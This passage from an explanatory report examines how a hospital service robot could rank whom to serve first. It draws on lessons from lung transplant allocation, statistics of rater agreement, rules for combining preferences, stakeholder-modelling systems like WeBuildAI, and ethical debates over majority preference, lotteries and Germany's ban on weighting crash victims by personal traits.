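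According to people who commented on the change, it took effect on May 7, 2026. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objects that the board overrode a unanimous committee and skipped the usual public comment beforehand. The first objection is accurate about the main vote but leaves out the fallback vote. The second is hard to answer because more than five months passed between the emergency vote and the new weights, enough time for a public comment period like the one on the original score, which took two months.

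The comment period opened only afterwards and closed on July 3. By the foundation's count, nearly 350 people had already used its letter template to object, more than had taken part in the 2020 exercise. The letters show that many people want the change reversed, but they can't be used to set new weights because they all make the same request. The emergency measure expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it.

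The dispute also affects other organs. When the board voted in November 2025, OPTN had paused work on similar scores for kidneys, livers and other organs, and members discussed what the lung decision would mean for restarting that work. The lung weights would not transfer directly. Kidneys, for example, tolerate more time outside the body, so distance matters less. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* asks each organ's committee to explain how its score would change the balance between utility, equity and transparency.

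### Adapting the method for a robot

A hospital could borrow much of this process. OPTN published its weights with an interactive tool that lets anyone change them and see how the order of patients on sample lists would change. Before the hospital chose its grades, nurses could try different ones on a previous day's robot requests. They might accept a high grade for urgency in principle, then notice that it leaves one ward waiting all afternoon.

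The lung simulations also suggest that average waiting times could improve while patients in wheelchairs fell further behind everyone else, as type O patients did. The hospital would need to compare the groups again once the robot was working, and to agree beforehand who could correct the grades. It should also record each time staff override the robot, and why. Frequent overrides might mean that the grades are wrong or that staff are taking shortcuts, and the lung dispute shows how hard it is to tell which without a record of the reasons.

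Other parts of lung allocation depend on time and institutions that a robot lacks. An organ procurement organization can spend hours on one lung, and a review board can consider a patient whose score seems wrong. Alice and Bob need an answer within seconds and have no review board, so the robot would need a simple way to call a member of staff and a safe default if nobody came.

Lung scores also use conditions taken from medical records and tests, whereas a robot may have only what people tell it, as with the three patients who all claim emergencies.

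The robot's operator would at least get feedback sooner than the lung committee. An SRTR representative warned the committee that deaths on the lung list are too rare to show the effect of a policy change quickly. A hospital could record a waiting time for each of the hundred people a robot serves in a day, and could notice within weeks that one group was waiting longer, well before anyone was seriously harmed.

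## How disagreement among raters is measured and handled

The lung exercise published each group's answers separately, so readers could see that hospital professionals and organ procurement staff wanted different things. Other methods in the earlier cases make disagreement harder to find, or hide it completely.

| Case | How much people disagreed | Could anyone see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Airport and mall robots | Unknown, since researchers invented the users | Yes, once real people fill in profiles, because these stay separate |
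| Elevator pilot | Unknown | No: the robot learned only the top and bottom choices |
| Annie's medicine | No 75 percent majority on about half of the questions | Yes |
| Moral Machine | Large differences between countries | Only partly: the averages hide splits between players |
| Kidney exchange | Models of different people disagreed on 27 percent of cases | Not in the pooled scores, but in later studies |
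| Lung allocation | One group ranked former donors first and the others ranked them near the bottom | Yes in the 2020 report, no in the final weights |

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, compare three sets of answers on a common scale by treating each person's weights as an arrow and measuring the angle between two people's arrows, from 0 degrees for identical priorities to 180 for opposite ones. If the cases vary evenly in every direction, the probability that two people order a pair of cases differently is the angle divided by 180. Real requests may not vary this evenly.

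The last two columns below follow from their published figures. The final column shows how often the average of everyone's weights puts a pair in the same order as the least satisfied person would.

| Answers about | Sets of weights | Average angle | Pairs two people order differently | Pairs on which the average suits the least satisfied person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes (Moral Machine) | 137 | 21° | 12% | 81% |
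| Food donations | 19 | 62° | 34% | 58% |
| Kidneys | 404 | 57° | 32% | 33% |

One person in the kidney data would disagree with the average on two pairs out of three, more often than if they chose at random. Baharav and colleagues still call the people in each set highly similar.

### Measuring agreement on grades

The angle between two sets of weights measures how much the sets differ overall. Two common measures of agreement for grades from 1 to 5 are the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha. In an invented example, five nurses grade four conditions that might give a patient precedence.

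| Condition | Nurse 1 | Nurse 2 | Nurse 3 | Nurse 4 | Nurse 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health condition | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Small child | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Old age | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Anxiety in crowds | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The variance measures how far the grades lie from their average. It is the sum of the squared distances from that average, divided by one less than the number of nurses.

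Small children and old age both have an average grade of 3. The nurses nearly agree about small children, but on old age one group graded above 3 and the other below it. A robot using averages would therefore give old age a grade that none of the nurses chose.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in the grades comes from differences between the conditions. Its simplest version is:

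ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

Here k is the number of raters, W is the average variance within a condition, and B is k times the variance of the condition averages. For the nurses, W is 1.275 and B is 6.53, so the ICC is 5.26 / 11.63, or about 0.45. If all five nurses had agreed on the grade for each condition, the ICC would be 1.

Without old age, the ICC rises from 0.45 to 0.78. A hospital that looked only at the lower figure might distrust all four grades, even though most of the disagreement is about old age.

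Nurses 1 and 2 put the four conditions in the same order, but Nurse 2 grades each one a point lower. For these two alone, the simple ICC is 0.74. A "consistency" version of the ICC ignores differences in the raters' overall level and gives 1. Kendall's W, the measure used for the rankings in Annie's case, would also give 1. The right version of the ICC depends on what the robot does with the grades. Nurse 2's lower level is harmless if the robot only compares one grade with another, but it can change the result if the robot adds grades up, as in the example of the grandmother with the toddler.

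Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For grades, D_observed is the average squared difference between two nurses' grades for the same condition, here 2.55. D_expected is the average squared difference between any two grades in the table, regardless of condition, here 4.21. Alpha is 1 − 2.55 / 4.21, or about 0.39. An alpha of zero means that raters agree no more than chance would predict, and a negative alpha means that they agree less. Alpha also works when some raters skip some conditions, and other versions handle rankings or yes-or-no answers.

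Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. These limits come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories and a mismatch usually means that somebody made a mistake. But two nurses who disagree about how much old age should matter may both be reporting their real views, so better training would not necessarily raise alpha.

Both measures can also make close agreement look poor. If the nurses had graded every condition 4 or 5, no two grades would be more than a point apart, but alpha could still be near zero because the conditions would hardly differ in their grades. Publishing how many people chose each grade alongside any summary figure is safer. It would also show the two camps on old age, which neither measure can distinguish from randomly scattered grades.

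### Why raters differ

Raters can give different grades because they are careless, change their own answers over time, understand the question differently, or hold conflicting moral values. Only the last calls for a decision about whose values the robot should follow. Researchers can't distinguish these four causes from a single round of grading, but they can with a few additions to the study.

| Source of the spread | How to test for it | What would point to it |
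|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Include questions with an obvious answer | Wrong answers even to these |
| Unstable answers | Repeat the questions some days later | Steady answers to easy questions, reversals on close ones |
| Different readings | Give half the raters, chosen at random, a more detailed description | Less spread in that half |
| Moral conflict | Ask those who still differ for their reasons | Steady answers, the same facts and different reasons |

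Repeating the questions also shows how much of the spread comes from unstable answers. Suppose the nurses grade old age again a week later, and the squared difference between each nurse's two grades averages 1. Half of that, 0.5, is the variance due to unstable answers. The original variance was 3.5, so lasting differences between the nurses would account for about 3.0.

The more detailed description would then help explain the remaining 3.0. "Elderly" might mean a fit woman of 66 to Nurse 1 and a frail man of 90 to Nurse 3. If the nurses agreed once they knew which patient the question was about, the hospital should rewrite the condition instead of averaging the two grades. If they still disagreed, their reasons could show, for instance, whether one of them objects to counting age at all.

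None of the six cases combined all of these tests. The kidney researchers came closest because they both repeated questions and conducted interviews, but they didn't interview the same people whose reversals they measured.

Careless analysis can hide disagreement too. Chen, Surendran and colleagues asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts whether deception was acceptable while helping an older adult sort pills or playing a game with a child (*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, 2022). Only the experts could answer "uncertain", which they did 22 percent of the time for the pills and 38 percent for the game. The researchers removed those answers before their analysis.

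Some of those experts may have been torn, while others may not have known the moral theory they had to apply. A robot's designer could learn something important about the case from the first group's answers but not from the second's. The experts also applied assigned theories while the public gave its own views, so the gap between their answers does not measure how much experts and the public disagree.

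### Choosing a rule for combining grades

If the conflict is real, somebody must choose how to combine the grades, and the choice can determine who goes first. The mean reflects how far apart the grades are, but a single extreme grade can move it. The median, or middle grade, resists extreme answers but can fail to reflect a large minority. Old age has a median of 2, which would still be 2 if Nurses 3 and 4 had given it a 3 instead of a 5.

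The Borda count uses only the order in which each rater ranks the options. With m options, the option in position k gets m − k points, so four conditions ranked by a nurse get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The option with the most points across all raters comes first.

Suppose an elderly man and a parent with a small child both need the robot, and Nurse 3 lowers her grade for small children from 3 to 2. Her ranking stays the same, but the parent's average falls to 2.8.

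| Rule | Parent with a small child | Elderly man | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.0 | The man |
| Median | 3 | 2 | The parent |
| Borda count, four conditions | 8 | 7 | The parent |
| Borda count without crowd anxiety | 3 | 4 | The man |

The result changes in the last row even though neither person is anxious in crowds and no nurse has changed her mind. Nurses 1 and 2 rank crowd anxiety between small children and old age, which gives the parent an extra point from each of them. Without that condition, the parent loses both points and the man wins. A hospital that uses a Borda count should therefore settle the list of conditions before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager could change who goes first by adding a condition that applies to neither person.

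The hospital could also keep the two camps' grades separate and use them only where they agree. All five nurses put a health condition above a small child, so the robot could always follow that order. They split three to two on whether a small child or old age should come first, so in those cases the robot could use a default rule such as first come, first served.

The robot could also use a lottery, picking one nurse at random for each decision and following her order, which would put the parent first 60 percent of the time. Unlike the median or a majority vote, this gives the minority some influence. But an elderly man who has to wait on Monday and not on Tuesday, in identical circumstances, may find this arbitrary, and staff could not tell him in advance whether he would have to wait.

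### Giving a minority its share

A robot makes the same kind of decision many times, so a small disadvantage to one group of raters can become permanent. Suppose 60 percent of raters want older people first, 40 percent want younger people first just as strongly, and neither group cares about anything else. Averaging their weights puts the older person first every time, so the 40 percent never get their way.

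Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean as a remedy. It chooses the weights whose squared angles to everybody's own weights have the smallest average. In this example, if a is the angle to the majority's weights, the rule minimises:

0.6a² + 0.4(180 − a)²

The answer is a = 72 degrees, which is 72 / 180, or 40 percent, of the way to the minority's position. The resulting order therefore agrees with the majority on 60 percent of pairs and with the minority on 40 percent. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean gives every group whose members have identical weights at least its proportional share in the long run, if cases vary evenly in every direction.

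In this example, no compromise based on age alone can produce a 60–40 split, because the robot must prefer either older or younger people. The angular mean produces the split by adding another characteristic, such as crowd anxiety, and weighting it about three times as heavily as age. Each group gets its share, but mostly for a reason that neither group gave. Choosing between the two groups' rules by lottery would produce the same shares without this problem.

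With the original crash, food and kidney data, choosing between the mean and the angular mean hardly mattered, since they lay within about one degree of each other. Baharav and colleagues then kept only the two characteristics on which people's weights differed most. With the kidney data reduced in this way, the least satisfied person got 0.3 of a proportional share under the mean and 3.3 shares under the angular mean. With 404 people, however, one share is agreement on only about 0.25 percent of pairs, and 3.3 shares is still less than 1 percent, so the guarantee means little to a person with unusual views.

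A modified Borda count did much better, at 76 shares, or about 19 percent of pairs. It picks the first person in the queue, reduces the influence of the raters who most supported that choice, and then picks the next. The method only helps when the robot must order several people, and the order of two people may depend on who else is waiting.

### Letting models of people vote

Another way to preserve individual differences is to model each person separately and let the models vote on every decision. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh nonprofit mentioned earlier. Its staff had been choosing by hand which food pantry or other organisation got each donation, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

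The researchers recruited 23 participants (one of them a couple) from a food donation service's staff, donors, recipients and volunteer drivers, whose interests differ. Sending food to the nearest recipient organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods may receive less.

Participants built their models over several sessions:

1. They compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A program estimated each person's weights from these choices.
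2. Those who wanted more control wrote a scoring rule of their own. Thirteen people also answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.
3. Participants saw how both models worked and what they would decide, then chose the one that represented them better.

For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The staff member who makes the decision sees the recommended organisations with their Borda scores and the average rank each stakeholder group gave them. If volunteers rank a pantry low and recipient organisations rank it high, the staff member can see the disagreement before the food leaves. A hospital could show nurses the same kind of information when patients and staff disagree about whom a robot should serve.

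When Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), the system gave more priority to organisations in areas with more poverty, lower incomes and less access to food. Participants also trusted the system and considered it fair, but they had spent up to a year helping to build it, which may have made them view it more favourably than people who encounter it later.

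Lee and colleagues built no models for the people who eat the food, so even a vote that was fair to the voters could leave out those with most at stake. Staff at the recipient organisations represented these clients instead, partly because clients seldom know how the food arrives and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white, and only 15 completed every individual session.

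*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises a broader objection to such systems, arguing that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Someone who thinks the nonprofit should collect different food, or more of it, can't say so by choosing between two pantries. Lee and colleagues partly avoid this problem because most of their factors came from earlier interviews with stakeholders, but they still dropped factors they had no reliable data for.

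### Negotiating before anyone sets a grade

Discussion lets people question the choices and may clear up differences in interpretation before they affect the numbers. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a citizens' committee that uses discussion to distribute a budget. Before it funds any project, the committee chooses a few areas of impact, votes on how much each should count, and decides how much of the budget should instead follow members' individual votes. A hospital committee could likewise set its robot's weights before anyone knows which patients will be waiting.

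*Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, by Menon, Carta and colleagues, proposes a workshop method called EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems). Teams of four to ten people get a plain description of a robot, a list of principles such as safety, privacy, obedience and fairness, and a block with sliding bars, a little like a Jenga tower. Each bar stands for two competing principles, and the team slides it to show which should count for more.

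In the first phase, a team invents situations in which principles conflict, for example when a user asks the robot for an alcoholic drink. In the second, it swaps situations with another team and decides what the robot should do. A team earns one point for each situation that the other team considers valid, two for agreeing on the robot's behaviour, and three for naming realistic circumstances in which it would accept a different behaviour.

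That last question is useful because it can reveal a condition under which people who disagree would accept the same action. One person may want the robot to obey and another may want it to refuse, but both might accept refusal if the user had agreed to it beforehand. The points for agreement are more troubling. A team loses two points if a member still objects, so members may hide their objections and the team's record may show a consensus that never existed.

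Fewer than 20 people took part in the pilot. After the workshop, participants without a robotics background rated their understanding of the ethical issues at 3.8 out of 5 on average, up from 2.6. But 93 percent of all participants had a background in design, so they were not typical patients. Teams used the block for 45 percent of the first phase and hardly at all in the second, when they had to settle their priorities. This suggests that the block helped people think of conflicts more than resolve them.

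Menon and colleagues also made a digital version for people who can't or don't want to attend a workshop. Users watch short videos and move the bars on their own, so a researcher could calculate alpha from the positions. In one video, a robot completes a task for a user who is struggling but gives only minimal help to another who could manage with effort, which is close to the question of who deserves precedence. The study reports how easy the tool was to use, but neither version includes a measure of how much people disagreed.

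A robot's designers could combine private settings with group discussion. People would set the bars alone, discuss their differences, then set the bars again in private. The first settings would record the original disagreement, and the second would show whether discussion had changed people's minds or only stopped them from voicing their disagreement.

### Robots that mediate or weigh reasons

These methods settle priorities in advance, but two people may also disagree in front of the robot. *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, by Civit, Stower and colleagues, lists nine possible responses. For example, the robot could wait for the users to agree, pick a preference at random, follow an expert, look for a compromise, alternate between preferences in proportion to their strength, or discuss the matter with everyone.

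In one example, a nutritionist wants a user to eat less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. The robot might offer water and explain the nutritionist's reason. Nobody has tested which response works best. Explanations could also reveal private information. In a queue, telling Alice why Bob should go first might mean telling her about his heart condition.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot weigh the users' reasons instead. Their robot tests older people for frailty, and has to decide whether to repeat a test that went wrong when the patient and the caregiver disagree. Each reason starts with a base score b between 0 and 1, and may support or attack an option or another reason. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting reasons and subtracts those of the attacking ones. It uses the result,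 E, to calculate the option's strength:

strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is above zero

strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose every base score is 0.5. The caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the test, including that people deserve a second chance, and the patient objects that she is short of time. E for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.6. The strength for not repeating is 0.4, so the robot will repeat the test.

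Then the patient loses her balance. The robot adds its own reason, the risk of a fall, with a strength of 0.6 because the observation supports it. E drops to −0.1, and the strength of repeating drops to 0.495, below the 0.505 for not repeating. The robot changes its decision without retraining, and staff can trace the change to one event.

This openness is an advantage over an average, but the method also favors whoever lists more reasons. If the caregiver had given only one reason at the start, the two sides would have tied. A confident caregiver could split one concern into three, while a tired patient might offer only "I feel unwell". The base scores are also a kind of grade that somebody has to set. Civit and colleagues suggest that a caregiver's reasons about health might deserve higher scores, but warn that this could override the patient's autonomy.

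The designers' choice of reasons also affects whose side the robot takes. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test and the patient refused, the robot sided with the patient in 83 percent of the 262,144 possible combinations of reasons. Without the reasons about falling, the figure was 50 percent. Both figures are shares of possible combinations, so they show how strongly the list of reasons favours caution but don't predict how often patients would get their way in real disputes.

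Civit and colleagues drew up the list with health professionals and care recipients but have not yet tested the system in a real-world setting. They suggest adding a safeguard against users who manipulate the outcome. A robot that decides who goes first would need this safeguard even more.

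## Whether agreement among people justifies a priority grade

Agreement among raters would not settle whether a robot should do what they want. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 people whom its only robot should help first, and 950 of them give younger patients a higher grade than older ones. Even if their answers are stable and nobody misunderstood the question, it remains open whether the robot may leave an 80-year-old waiting because of her age.

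The 950 answers might be evidence that the grade is right, as when many witnesses report the same thing. Or they might work like a vote, permitting the hospital to use the grade whether or not it is right. People who defend surveys use both arguments, and an objection to one often does not refute the other.

### The case for following the majority

Noothigattu and colleagues argue for combining people's opinions because they see no alternative. Philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries, so nobody can give a programmer the correct ones, but a machine still has to act. Combining opinions at least gives it an answer. Engineers could add ethical or legal principles later, and the program would use the public's choice wherever those principles left a case open. For instance, a hospital could now forbid its robot to consider ethnicity without first settling every other question.

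Noothigattu and colleagues also quote an argument by Conitzer and others that a combined judgement may be morally better than any individual's, because personal mistakes cancel out. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when this works. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it. The majority will then be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. The 950 answers show that people share a view on age, but we can't tell from the number of answers whether that view is an insight or a prejudice.

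Vanderelst and Willems, who surveyed people about Annie's care robot, rely less on the idea that there is a right answer. They think the ethical limits on a human or a robot depend on what their social group accepts. This is convincing for some norms. For example, if everyone in a waiting room takes a numbered ticket, pushing ahead is wrong largely because the others are relying on the tickets.

The argument from agreement is less convincing for age. If acceptance were enough to make a norm right, anyone who objected to a popular injustice would have been mistaken until enough people agreed with them. Vanderelst and Willems could reply that groups revise their norms, and that objectors bring this about. But objectors need a reason other than popularity, because their view isn't popular yet.

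In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) discuss what policymakers should do with the Moral Machine's results. They argue on democratic grounds that a policy's fit with public preferences counts in its favour, although other reasons can outweigh it. They also note that philosophers often give an intuition more credit when people from different cultures share it, provided nobody has traced it to a bias.

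### Why critics reject survey results

The bioethicist John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" and thought it outrageous that preferences might decide who is spared. Savulescu and colleagues share some of his concerns and cite smaller studies in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners and some discriminated by race, class or disability. No level of support would justify programming a machine to save one's own ethnic group first. Most people once held views about women that we now regard as prejudice, and future generations may regard some of our own views the same way. Answers to moral dilemmas can also change with a person's mood or the wording of the question.

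Taking the grades from moral theory instead is difficult because the theories conflict. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians say we must divert it. Some deontologists, who think certain acts are wrong even when they have better results, say we must not. A strict egalitarian would presumably toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance.

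A hospital could pick whichever ethical theory suited its existing plans. The theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions about cases, and there is evidence that wording affects those intuitions too. Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks theory alone can produce the grades, but it does little to support the 950. A critic can accept that every method uses intuitions and still ask the hospital why younger patients should come first. "Most people want it" does not explain why an 80-year-old should wait.

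It also matters who the 950 are. If they include nearly all the patients over 80, the people who would have to wait have accepted the rule, but if all 50 dissenters are over 80, everybody else has voted to go ahead of them. A hospital should therefore publish separately the answers of the people who would lose by a grade. Even their agreement has limits, because an old woman who is willing to give up her own place has no right to give up her neighbour's.

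Personal profiles seem to avoid this problem, because each person makes concessions only for themselves. But Savulescu and colleagues oppose personal settings for cars. They cite earlier research in which 76 percent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. Yet on a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it protected them and their family, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. If everybody bought the protective car, they would all face more danger from other people's cars.

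Robot users would have less reason to be selfish than car users, since they risk a delay rather than their lives. Personal profiles are therefore easier to defend for robots than for cars, although such profiles still put generous users at a disadvantage.

### Testing public judgements against principles

Savulescu and colleagues propose a middle way that they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. The collective version starts from the public's judgements instead of one person's, and aims for a policy without trying to settle which moral theory is correct.

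1. Screen the answers. Researchers check that people understood the question, had time to think and represent the population, and that their answers don't depend on wording or the order of the questions.
2. Compare what remains with the main moral theories, professional guidelines and widely shared principles.
3. Deliberate. Where possible, citizens' juries discuss the issue first. Policymakers then work with ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and the people most affected.
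4. Reject any preference that all or most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is. A preference that fits several theories has a strong claim to shape the policy.

They try this on four preferences about whom to save, using three theories. In their version of the Kantian approach, everyone has equal dignity, so it is wrong to sacrifice some people for the good of others. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being. Under contractualism, the right rule is the one people would choose if they did not know which affected person they would be.

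| Public preference | Kantian approach | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Against, if read strictly | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | Against | For | For, at least when the gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities only | Needs more evidence |

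The last row shows how a large majority may depend on a factual mistake. In a study by one of the three, people consistently favoured the non-disabled patient, even when the other patient's disability was mild. Surveys suggest that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives, but most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, so surveying more people would not correct the mistake.

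The age preference may not pass even the first step, screening. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine data robust, partly because the sample was huge. But most people in Bigman and Gray's survey chose equal treatment when it was an option. A preference that depends so much on the available answers has not passed the screening while the survey's wording of that option is still in dispute.

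Correcting what people say by looking at what they do, as Savulescu and colleagues suggest, is not always safe either. In their example, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of those who receive the diagnosis do. The two groups may differ, however, because women who would never end a pregnancy have less reason to take the test. Similarly, pedestrians who step aside for a robot may not agree that it should go first.

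A bigger difficulty is that Savulescu and colleagues don't say how to handle a widespread preference that some ethical theories support and others reject, such as a preference based on age. Their method gives its clearest answers on gender and ethnicity, but a hospital probably didn't need the method to settle those questions.

It is still useful for age, because it makes the hospital look for the reason behind the preference. In a crash, the usual reason for saving a younger person is that she has more years to lose. Nobody loses years of life by waiting ten minutes for a guide robot. Waiting is more painful or risky for some people in a queue than for others, and that difference will more often favour the old. The 950 may have applied a judgement about life and death to a situation where the main reason for it is missing.

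The same is true of the best-known argument that age limits can be fair, which *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* credits to Harris himself. This "fair innings" argument holds that resources should go towards giving everyone a reasonable span of life, around 70 years when he first wrote and perhaps 80 now. Such a rule need not be prejudiced, since everyone who lives long enough is both young and old at some point. But the argument is about who gets to live to 70, so it gives a robot no reason to bring water to a 30-year-old before an older person. Harris also argued, against schemes that maximise healthy years, that justice requires treating people's claims to a long and good life equally.

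In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) compare collective reflective equilibrium with referendums on whether people's responsibility for their own ill health should affect their treatment. They conclude that referendums often give results too coarse to capture people's reasons, while their method can bring out the conditions under which people would accept a policy. They argue for this conclusion but don't test it by experiment, and Savulescu helped to devise the method they favour. Still, if the hospital held a yes-or-no vote on age, the result would not reveal that many of the 950 were really thinking of small children.

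### Fair procedure as a source of legitimacy

Another approach accepts that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about who should come first, and asks whether they could all accept the way the decision was made. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a well-known version for health insurers, which have to decide what not to pay for. They call it accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions. For a hospital robot, these might mean:

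- **Publicity:** patients can read the grades and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing out the robot's time. "She needs her medicine soon" qualifies, and "he is an executive" does not.
- **Appeals and revision:** people can challenge a grade, and the hospital changes it if they turn out to be right.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the hospital meets the other three conditions.

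In this scheme, a survey is one source of reasons, but a hospital that surveyed a million people and kept the grades secret would fail the first condition. The lung score does better on this test than any of the robot systems because its weights are public and it has a review board, although the public comment period on its 2026 change came late.

Critics object that a fair procedure can produce an unfair rule. Daniels and Sabin can reply that their relevance condition should exclude the worst such rules. But applying that condition requires a moral judgement. Fair-minded people disagree about whether age is relevant, so a committee could meet all four conditions whether it adopted or rejected the age grade.

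The procedure adds a way to find and correct mistakes, and an explanation for the person who has to wait. This is worth less with a robot than with an insurer. A patient who wins an appeal against an insurer may still get the treatment, but one who wins an appeal against a robot's grade has already waited, so the change only helps later patients.

### Equal claims, lotteries and queues

Some philosophers would question the need for a grade at all. John Taurek argued that a rescuer who can reach either one person or a group of five should toss a coin, because this gives each person an equal chance. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, only two of 109 participants preferred the coin, and the other 107 chose to save the five. But a robot that must choose between Alice and Bob faces one person on each side, so the most common objection to Taurek, that the rescuer should save the larger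 group, does not apply.

John Broome's theory of fairness explains why a lottery might be right in such cases. He distinguishes claims, which are reasons to give a person something because she is owed it, from other reasons, such as the good it would do overall. He holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, only one can receive it, but a lottery can at least give them equal chances.

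When claims are unequal, the same reasoning may favour unequal chances. Suppose two patients need the robot at the same time, and one has a claim of strength 3 and the other a claim of strength 1. A weighted lottery would send the robot to the first patient 75 percent of the time and to the second 25 percent. A robot that compares grades would go to the first patient every time.

Someone who puts greater need first can reply that these chances can be cruel. If the first patient is in severe pain and the second wants a magazine, the lottery leaves the first in pain one time in four. Broome can accept this criticism because he thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. The lottery is most plausible when needs are nearly equal, and the participants in that study seem to have agreed. They gave priority to infants who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference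 was as small as 40 years versus 41.

A robot also differs from a kidney in that it can serve both people, one after the other. It distributes waiting time, which the hospital can share out over a day or a week. A patient who gave way in the morning could go first in the afternoon. Taking turns serves much of the purpose of a lottery without making anyone's treatment depend on luck.

A queue has practical advantages over lotteries and grades. Patients don't have to reveal a medical condition, they gain nothing by inventing one, and they can see why they are waiting. Unlike a lottery, though, a queue favours people who can walk fast or easily reach the call button.

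The strongest position seems to be that the robot should serve a clearly greater need first and use a queue or a lottery when needs are close. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference counts as clear. Agreement among raters is a reasonable guide here, because that decision doesn't involve ranking one sort of person above another.

### Grading a need and grading a kind of person

A grade for "in severe pain" concerns what will happen to someone who has to wait, whereas a grade for "elderly" concerns what kind of person she is. Most arguments against majority rule apply much more strongly to the second type of grade, because majorities have long undervalued some kinds of people, while anyone may be in pain one day. The profiles in the robot systems mix the two types.

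| Entry in a profile | Need it may stand for | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | Difficulty standing | Includes a fit woman of 70, leaves out a man of 40 with a bad back |
| Disabled people | Depends on the disability and the task | Treats deafness and paralysis alike |
| People with a small child | A child who can't wait for the bathroom | Includes a parent whose baby is asleep |
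| People in urgency | Missing a flight or a treatment | Says nothing about how much a delay would cost |

Suppose that in one week 100 patients over 75 and 400 younger patients ask for the robot, and that 30 of the older group and 20 of the younger group cannot stand for ten minutes. A priority grade for being over 75 would give precedence to 70 people who can stand that long, and would miss 20 of the 50 who can't. A grade for being unable to stand for ten minutes would cover all 50, if the robot could identify them.

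That proviso is the best argument for grading kinds. Age appears on a patient's record and is hard to fake, while asking everyone about their legs is intrusive and encourages people to exaggerate. A hospital might reasonably use age as a first guess and let anybody correct it. But it should be able to say which need age stands for, and check how often the guess is wrong. The hypothetical grade for the young fails the first requirement, because nobody has named a need that younger patients have more of.

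### Germany's rule for unavoidable crashes

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gives the clearest official rejection of grading kinds of people. The German transport minister appointed the commission, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. Its rules strictly prohibit any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Savulescu and colleagues use the commission as their example of the Kantian approach, but because of this allowance for reducing injuries, it is less opposed to counting lives than it appears in the table above.

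The commission doubted that anyone could write acceptable rules for choosing between one life and another. Such a choice depends on the actual situation, which a court can consider when it judges a human driver afterwards, but a programmer has to decide in advance.

In 2021, Germany put part of this into law. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, as amended up to May 2026), requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. A carmaker therefore could not use the Moral Machine's age preference in Germany even if every German supported it.

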